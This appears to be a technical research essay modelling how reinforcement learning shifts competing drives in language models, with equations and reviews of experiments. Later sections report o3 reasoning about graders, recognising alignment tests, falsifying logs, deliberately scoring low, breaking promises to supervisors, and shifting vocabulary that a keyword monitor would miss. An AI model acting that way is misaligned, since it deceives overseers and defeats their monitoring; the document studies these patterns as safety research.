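The covariance rule resembles a general equation for evolutionary change that George Price published in 1970. Let θ be a trait, such as height, and let ω be relative fitness, meaning a type's growth relative to the population average. The change in the average trait is

Δθ̄ = Cov(ω, θ) + E(ω Δθ)

The first term covers selection, in which types with more or less of the trait become more common. The second covers changes within the types, averaged with weights that reflect their growth.

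The mixture model is a special case. If episodes are the population, reward is fitness, and an episode's trait value is 1 when the hack controls it and 0 otherwise, then the covariance between trait and reward is p(1 − p)s, where p is the hack's share and s is its reward advantage. This is the replicator equation. The second term is zero because the mixture model's drives never change, but it is nonzero if drives improve with practice.

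In the voting model, the population consists of actions, and the trait is a drive's vote for each one. Under a natural gradient, the covariance gives the growth of the drive's average vote, which is exactly the selection term in the Price equation. Under a plain gradient, it gives the growth of the drive's strength instead.

Frank (2025), in *The Price Equation Reveals a Universal Force–Metric–Bias Law of Algorithmic Learning*, builds a common framework for learning algorithms on this equation. He writes the selection term as a product,

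Cov(ω, θ) = M f

where M is the table of covariances among the traits and f lists the slopes of fitness with respect to each trait, holding the others constant. Adding a term for bias, such as momentum, and another for noise gives a formula that covers natural selection, Bayesian updating, stochastic gradient descent and Adam. In the voting model, with reward as fitness and votes as traits, a plain gradient changes the strengths at the rate M f and a natural gradient at the rate f.

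A trained network has one set of weights rather than a population of them, but Frank argues that the formula still applies. As a population narrows around its average, the slopes become ordinary gradients, and the update can be calculated from M, f and the other terms without the underlying frequencies. But M describes existing variation in a population, whereas in a learning algorithm it comes from the designer's choice of how to measure steps. Frank calls the law a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. It organises the terms of an update but cannot predict which drive will win.

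For a single network, the chain rule gives a similar equation without any population. If x is any measurable property of the network, a plain gradient changes it at the rate

dx/dt = ∇x · ∇R

where both gradients are taken with respect to the weights. The dot product, the same measure of overlap that governs transfer, takes the place of the covariance. If x is the share of a drive with a single adjustable log-odds, the formula gives [p(1 − p)]²s, the plain-gradient rule for a mixture.

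The research blog *Fruit of Preterition* makes the same comparison for several traits at once. Biologists predict the response to selection from a matrix G of inherited covariances. G equals JMJᵀ, where J contains each trait's response to each gene and M now describes the variation that mutation supplies. If mutations are independent and equally large, G reduces to JJᵀ. With weights in place of genes and outputs in place of traits, JJᵀ is the neural tangent kernel, which machine-learning researchers use to calculate how a gradient step aimed at one output changes the others.

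### Is gradient descent a form of natural selection?

One can also start from evolution and derive gradient descent. Suppose that:

- fitness is a fixed function of the genome, which is a list of continuous numbers of fixed length
- mutations are tiny and equally likely in every direction
- the population is a single parent whose exact copy and mutant offspring compete to replace it
- individuals never exchange genes.

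Let ε be a mutation and g the slope of fitness. To a first approximation, the mutant's relative chance of replacing its parent is 1 + κ g·ε, where κ measures how strict selection is. Mutations average zero, so the average successful mutation is

E[ε(1 + κ g·ε)] = κσ² g

where σ² is the variance of a mutation along each direction. On average, then, evolution takes a small step straight up the slope of fitness. A similar result holds for larger populations if genes mix thoroughly and mutations are so small that each spreads or disappears without affecting the others.

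Critics reply that this barely resembles biological selection, in which some individuals leave more descendants than the population average. In the simple model there is always one successor, just as there is always one network. Defenders answer that the parent can stand for a whole population in which each mutation either takes over or dies out before the next arrives, and that the version with gene mixing includes a real population.

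A second dispute is about fitness. Biologists usually measure it by number of offspring, relative to the other individuals alive at the time, whereas gradient descent climbs a fixed score. Defenders reply that "fitness" originally meant being suited to an environment, and that counting offspring is one way to measure this. But a fixed score excludes frequency dependence, and defenders concede that evolution with frequency dependence is closer to self-play than to ordinary gradient descent.

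The noise also differs. When stochastic gradient descent samples a batch of data, the same examples can push two weights up or down together every time. Mutations that are equally likely in every direction have no such pattern. Defenders suggest that a varying environment could produce one, and consider the remaining differences no more important than those between Adam and simpler optimisers. Critics reply that the differences between optimisers matter a great deal in practice, and that by such a loose standard almost any method that follows a slope would count as equivalent to gradient descent.

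The critics seem right that the two processes are not strictly equivalent. But the models of competing drives don't depend on comparing weights to genomes. The populations in these models are episodes or actions, whose probabilities rise and fall within one network, and the equations follow from the training algorithm.

*Continual learning with the neural tangent ensemble* (2024) shows that a classifier with N parameters can also be treated as a population, a weighted ensemble of N simpler classifiers. Updating each one's weight in the ensemble by Bayes' rule, which has the same form as multiplicative weights, matches a scaled and projected version of stochastic gradient descent. The simpler classifiers stay fixed only in the limit where training barely changes the network's internal features. Outside that limit they adapt as they compete, and the assumption of fixed drives fails in the same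 way.

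## Do language models in training follow these equations?

When researchers build competing drives into a small language model and then train it, the drive that earns the most reward comes to dominate, as the equations predict. It is much less clear whether this happens at the predicted speed, because most experiments start with drives that are already common or report only the beginning and end of a run, and several growth laws fit such results equally well. In models where researchers didn't build in the drives, reasoning about graders becomes more common during training, but the published results don't show how much extra reward it earns.

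### Alice and Bob

The closest test of the mixture formula is Barzdukas and colleagues' experiment with two characters, Alice and Bob. Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the opposite. The researchers wrote four answers to each of 375 multiple-choice science questions, one for each combination of label and character, and began each answer with the character's name. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B Instruct, a small Google model, on these 1,500 transcripts.

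Next they trained the model with GRPO on questions labelled A. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 regardless of the name. Over five runs, Alice's share rose from about one half to nearly one. The trained model scored 0.63 under label A, close to the 0.65 it had scored before any fine-tuning, so training kept most of its ability and changed which character used it.

The mixture formula predicts that if Alice's own accuracy stays constant, doubling her share will double the accuracy under label A, from 0.40 to 0.80. Barzdukas and colleagues attribute the slight mismatch with their results to their scoring method, which always took the model's most probable answer and so magnified small imbalances between the characters. When they sampled answers at random in preliminary runs, accuracy doubled from 0.30 to 0.60, as the formula predicts.

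Accuracy on the questions left out of training fell sharply in this experiment and in several variants of it. The table shows accuracy before and after reinforcement learning.

| Variant | Questions used in training | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B (main experiment) | 40% → 63% | 40% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 38% → 79% | 39% → 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31% → 65% | 35% → 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46% → 92% | 44% → 0% |
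| Wrong answers instead of refusals | 40% → 65% | 40% → 15% |
| Two real question sets, no labels | 17% → 34% | 37% → 0% |
| Characters replaced by reasoning language | 38% → 87% | 55% → 11% |

In the last variant, no name identifies the drive. When the model reasons in English, it answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B. When it reasons in Chinese, it does the reverse. Training used only label B and rewarded only correct answers. The share of Chinese reasoning rose from 42% to 97% under label B and from 40% to 95% under label A.

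This variant also tests the assumption that the drives themselves stay fixed. Before reinforcement learning, the model was right 88% of the time when it reasoned in Chinese under label B. If training changed only the shares, accuracy under label B should end at 97% of 88%, or 85%, and the observed figure was 87%. Under label A, the remaining English reasoning should give an accuracy of about 5%, and the observed figure was 11%, with a standard deviation of 6 points. The assumption therefore fits this case well. The shift in log-odds under the untrained label was about 0.9 times the shift under the trained one, so transfer was nearly complete.

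### Twenty policies and a moving cutoff

In a larger version, Barzdukas and colleagues used six labels and twenty policies, each answering under three labels and refusing under the other three. They trained on labels A, D and F. The share of ADF, the policy that answers under exactly those three, rose to one. Accuracy reached about 60% on the trained labels and fell to zero on the others.

This is a harder test than Alice and Bob, because nine of the other policies earn two-thirds as much as ADF. It also tests transfer, because ten of the twenty policies do equally well under each of the labels A, D and F alone. If each label had its own separate shares, ADF would have no advantage over the policies it ties with under any label. It won because a shift under one label carried over to the others.

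Another version started with a rare drive. The labels were years from 2024 to 2027, and each of three policies answered questions up to its own cutoff year and refused later ones. The fine-tuning transcripts were 80% from the 2024 policy, 15% from the 2025 policy and 5% from the 2026 policy. Training on questions labelled 2025 raised the 2025 policy's share to 81%, and further training on questions labelled 2026 raised the 2026 policy's share to 96%. Accuracy on questions labelled 2027 stayed at zero. Barzdukas and colleagues compare this to a developer who keeps retraining a model on recent tasks without changing how it will treat future ones.

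In the first of these two stages, the 2025 and 2026 policies earn equal reward because both answer questions labelled 2025. The replicator equation would preserve their initial ratio of three to one, so the 2025 policy could never exceed 75%. Under the plain gradient, or GRPO with large groups, its lead would grow, and by the time it reached 81% the 2026 policy would have about 7%. The observed 81% therefore looks like evidence that training amplifies the leading policy's advantage.

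The evidence is weak, though, because it is unclear what the 81% measures. The paper describes reading shares from the model's token probabilities in one place and counting names in the most probable answers in another. Counting the most probable answers exaggerates any lead. If the model gave the 2025 policy a probability of 75% on every prompt, counting would put its share at 100%.

Barzdukas and colleagues acknowledge that in these experiments they built the mixture into the model, that most of the policies output their own names, and that the tasks are small and artificial. They changed each of these features separately but found it hard to change them all at once. Even the reasoning-language version took several attempts to set up. They present the results as proof that such failures can happen, but don't claim that natural failures work the same way.

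The self-naming also makes the equations more likely to hold. A single word near the start of the answer determines which character is in control, so each drive nearly has its own logit. A drive without a name might depend on many weights that also serve other purposes.

### Graders that make mistakes

The equations can also describe a model that hasn't been divided into characters, if right and wrong answers are treated as the two types. The reward advantage of right answers is then J, Youden's index for the grader, which is its acceptance rate for right answers minus its acceptance rate for wrong ones. Rad and colleagues predicted that accuracy would rise when J is positive, stay roughly level when it is zero, and fall when it is negative.

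They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems with randomly flipped verdicts. Each setting had five training runs of 1,410 updates, with groups of eight answers and no KL penalty. They then measured accuracy on 594 other problems.

The table compares the results with predictions from Rad and colleagues' equation. The predictions assume that every problem starts at the average initial accuracy of 12.8%, and they use the run with a perfect grader to set the time scale.

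| J | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | used to set the scale | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 16.5% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.4% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.3% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 12.8% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 12.4% | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the theory, and when J is positive the speed is roughly right too. (The equation assumes large groups. With groups of eight, the prediction in the third row falls to 14.9%, and the others change by about half a point or less.)

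The equation fails badly in the last row. It predicts a drop of less than half a point, but the model ended up solving almost no problems. The push should have been about one-fifteenth as strong as in the run with a perfect grader, yet the model's log-odds moved nearly eight times as far, in the opposite direction.

Rad and colleagues suggest that a failing model may write longer answers and run into the length limit. The training software gives cut-off answers a reward of zero, which would add to the false rejections and lower J further. Parameters shared across problems may also explain part of the collapse. One change to the network can make almost every program fail, but no single change can make them all work. The equation gives each problem its own log-odds and leaves out this asymmetry.

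Most of the experiment tests only which type wins, which doesn't distinguish between the replicator equation, the plain gradient and GRPO. All three predict a reversal at J = 0, because each multiplies the speed by the reward advantage. The two settings with J = 0.3 do distinguish GRPO from the others, because only its division by the spread of rewards accounts for the difference between those settings. Accuracy never passed 21% in any run, so the experiment can't show whether a noisy grader eventually leads to the same accuracy as a perfect one.

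### Does reinforcement learning only reweight what is already there?

In the mixture model, training can make existing behaviours more or less common but cannot create new ones. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. If training only reweights existing behaviours, the original model should, given enough attempts, solve any problem the trained model can solve.

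In one training run, the model's single-attempt success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the fraction of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. The same pattern appeared in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. On a set of contest problems, the original model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could.

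To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models could solve. Most of these problems had at least one correct answer with valid reasoning. On two contest problems, the original model gave fairly high probability to the trained model's answers. By contrast, training a model to imitate a stronger one increased the number of problems it could solve, even with many attempts.

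Several later papers report similar findings, while others find signs of something new:

- *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) counts a solved problem as new knowledge only if the original model finished all eight of its attempts and got every one wrong. Such cases were rare. A problem that the original solves 5% of the time would still pass this test two times in three, so the true number may be lower still.
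- *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes the model's outputs without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors.
- *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) studies very small models that solve puzzles through explicit moves. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that were already there. On hard ones, it more often brought out correct moves that had been absent, but also more often strengthened wrong ones.
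- *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features with no detectable role in reasoning at early checkpoints and a clear one by the end. The paper argues that this rules out mere reweighting.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes two camps: researchers who expect training to produce new abilities and those who expect it to sharpen existing ones. It notes that the first camp often tests whether a model can combine simple skills in ways it could not before. According to a survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the effect of training probably depends on the starting model. Training sharpens choices on tasks the model can already do and may produce new behaviour on tasks just beyond its reach.

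The disagreement arises partly because it is hard to tell "absent" from "rare". A solution with a probability of one in a thousand is missing from 256 attempts 77% of the time. Likewise, a feature too weak to detect may still exist. Reweighting seems to be a good first approximation on familiar tasks, but none of these results shows that a share was exactly zero before training.

The results are also weak evidence about the growth laws. If rare solutions spread as quickly as the replicator equation allows, trained models should often solve problems that the original model missed in hundreds of attempts. This seems rare, which fits the slower growth of rare types under the plain gradient and GRPO. However, limited sampling could produce the same pattern, because a solution must appear in training to be rewarded.

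### Reasoning about graders during o3's training

OpenAI's Schoen and Nitishinskaya provide the most detailed record of a drive-like pattern that nobody planted, following o3 through part of its capabilities training. Although this training included no alignment tasks, the fraction of attempts at alignment tests in which the model reasoned that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, according to a 2025 paper on anti-scheming training by OpenAI and Apollo Research. On capability tests, the rate of reasoning about being in an alignment test stayed at zero, even though general reasoning about graders increased there too.

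Longer reasoning does not explain the increase. In one test, where the model could falsify logs to avoid a penalty, the reasoning stayed about the same length while the fraction that mentioned graders or oversight rose steadily. In another test, reasoning about evaluation increased over training when the model learned that a high score would block its deployment, but not when a low score would.

The odds of recognising an alignment test rose by a factor of about 13, but this doesn't show which growth law applies, because every law fits two endpoints equally well if the learning rate is free. The reward advantage is also unknown, because the post does not compare the rewards of training episodes with and without this reasoning. Successful reward hacking remained very rare in training, so if the reasoning increased reward, it probably did so in some other way. The change in reasoning also did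 not lead to a clear change in actions. In a test about power-seeking, reasoning about oversight increased while the rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it began.

The pattern may also have changed. During training, the model increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for oversight outside the scenario, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya had to read many transcripts to notice this. A monitor that searches for a fixed list of words would have measured a different curve. The equations assume that a drive stays the same drive while its share changes, which is hard to check when the vocabulary also shifts.

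The same training can also move different contexts in different directions. Between the end of this capabilities training and the deployed model, which also went through safety training, reasoning about graders and oversight changed as follows:

| Test | End of capabilities training | Deployed o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Deliberately scoring low | 23.5% | 54.5% |

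A single share for the whole model could not produce these changes, so the contexts must have at least partly separate shares. The large fall in the second row may mean that the model stopped thinking about graders in that test, or that it stopped writing those thoughts down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they cannot yet tell which.

### Measuring the effect of beliefs about the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* presents a method that instills opposite beliefs in two copies of a model, rather than relying on what the model writes. The researchers applied it to checkpoints of o3. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and that company leaders want honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish a coding task.

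At an early checkpoint, the model broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader wanted the task finished and 24% when it believed the grader wanted honesty. At a late checkpoint, the rates were 87% and 9%. In a second test, on falsifying reports, the gap was also small early and large late.

We can interpret these numbers with either of the models described earlier. In the mixture model, the gap between the two rates, which rose from 0.16 to 0.78, equals the share of episodes that follow the grader minus the share that follow the leaders. In the voting model, the gap in log-odds, which rose from 0.7 to 4.2, is twice the difference between the two drives' strengths. Tests with different baseline rates could show which model fits better. If the shares and strengths stay the same across tests, the mixture model predicts a constant gap in rates, while the voting model predicts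 a constant gap in log-odds.

The researchers also measured choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, at four checkpoints. At later checkpoints, the model more often chose the grader's preferred style over another authority's, while its choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed little. The increase was strong and almost steady in two of the four main coding tests, and smaller and less certain in the other two. Four points could in principle show some curvature, but a detailed curve would require much more fine-tuning, since each checkpoint needed 36 fine-tuned copies.

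The same method shows that training on reward hacking also raised the average gap in favour of the grader on one style choice, from 33 to 86 percentage points in the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. These figures compare each model before and after training, so they don't show the shape of the curve.

Anthropic's findings on Claude Fable 5, which the paper summarises, come closest to measuring a reward advantage. The model's internal activity distinguished tasks that were easier to hack from those that were harder, and this distinction grew over training, as did unwritten reasoning about graders. Training reward fell when researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, so the representation helped the model earn reward, although suppressing it may also have disrupted other useful computation.

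None of this establishes why the model follows the grader. In *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, a follow-up post about the same o3 checkpoints, the model must choose a number and is given a hint that the rewarded choice is one the instructions forbid. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early one or the deployed model, sometimes even when told that humans would review its reasoning. One commenter took this open gaming as a sign that the model wanted reward on the current episode for its own sake. A researcher behind the experiments replied that the reasoning is too convoluted to rule out a longer-term aim. Another post, *Models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, questions whether the published o3 transcripts show reasoning about graders at all. That objection applies less to the experiments with contrasting beliefs, because they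 measure what the model does.

### How to tell the growth laws apart

A planted drive that starts rare would give the clearest test. If its reward advantage is constant and its share p is well below one half, its log-odds rise at a rate proportional to pᵃ. The exponent a is 0 under the replicator equation, ½ under GRPO with very large groups if the rival always fails, and 1 under the plain gradient. Researchers could estimate a by plotting the growth rate of the log-odds against p on logarithmic axes and measuring the slope.

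A simpler version compares two stretches of the same run, so it doesn't require knowing the effective learning rate. The table assumes that a drive always succeeds and its rival always fails. It gives the time the drive takes to go from 1% to 10%, divided by the time it takes to go from 10% to 50%.

| Update rule | Ratio of times |
|---|---|
| Replicator equation | 1.1 |
| GRPO, very large groups | 2.7 |
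| GRPO, groups of 8 | 5.8 |
| Plain gradient | 7.1 |

The Alice and Bob experiment would need only small changes. Alice would start at 1% instead of 50%, and the researchers would measure her share by the probability of her name. Counting names in the most probable answers would not work, because the count could jump from zero to one when her probability passed 50%. Barzdukas and colleagues already evaluated the model after every update, which is often enough.

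The optimiser would make the result harder to interpret, because growth under Adam can resemble growth under either the replicator equation or GRPO with large groups, depending on the sampling noise. Repeating the run with plain stochastic gradient descent would help separate the optimiser's effect from the reward formula's.

For a natural run like o3's, one more checkpoint would help distinguish the equations if the reward advantage were constant. Halfway between the checkpoints at 2% and 20.6%, the share would be 6.8% under the replicator equation, 4.9% under GRPO with very large groups and 3.8% under the plain gradient. A thousand samples would usually be enough to distinguish 6.8% from 3.8%, but not 4.9% from 3.8%.

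An advantage that grows during training could make one law look like another, which is probably a bigger problem than sampling error. Researchers would need to record the average reward of training episodes with and without the pattern at every checkpoint, then check whether those rewards predict the next change in the pattern's share. They would also need to suppress the pattern in some episodes, because reasoning about the grader may be more common on tasks where the model would score well anyway.
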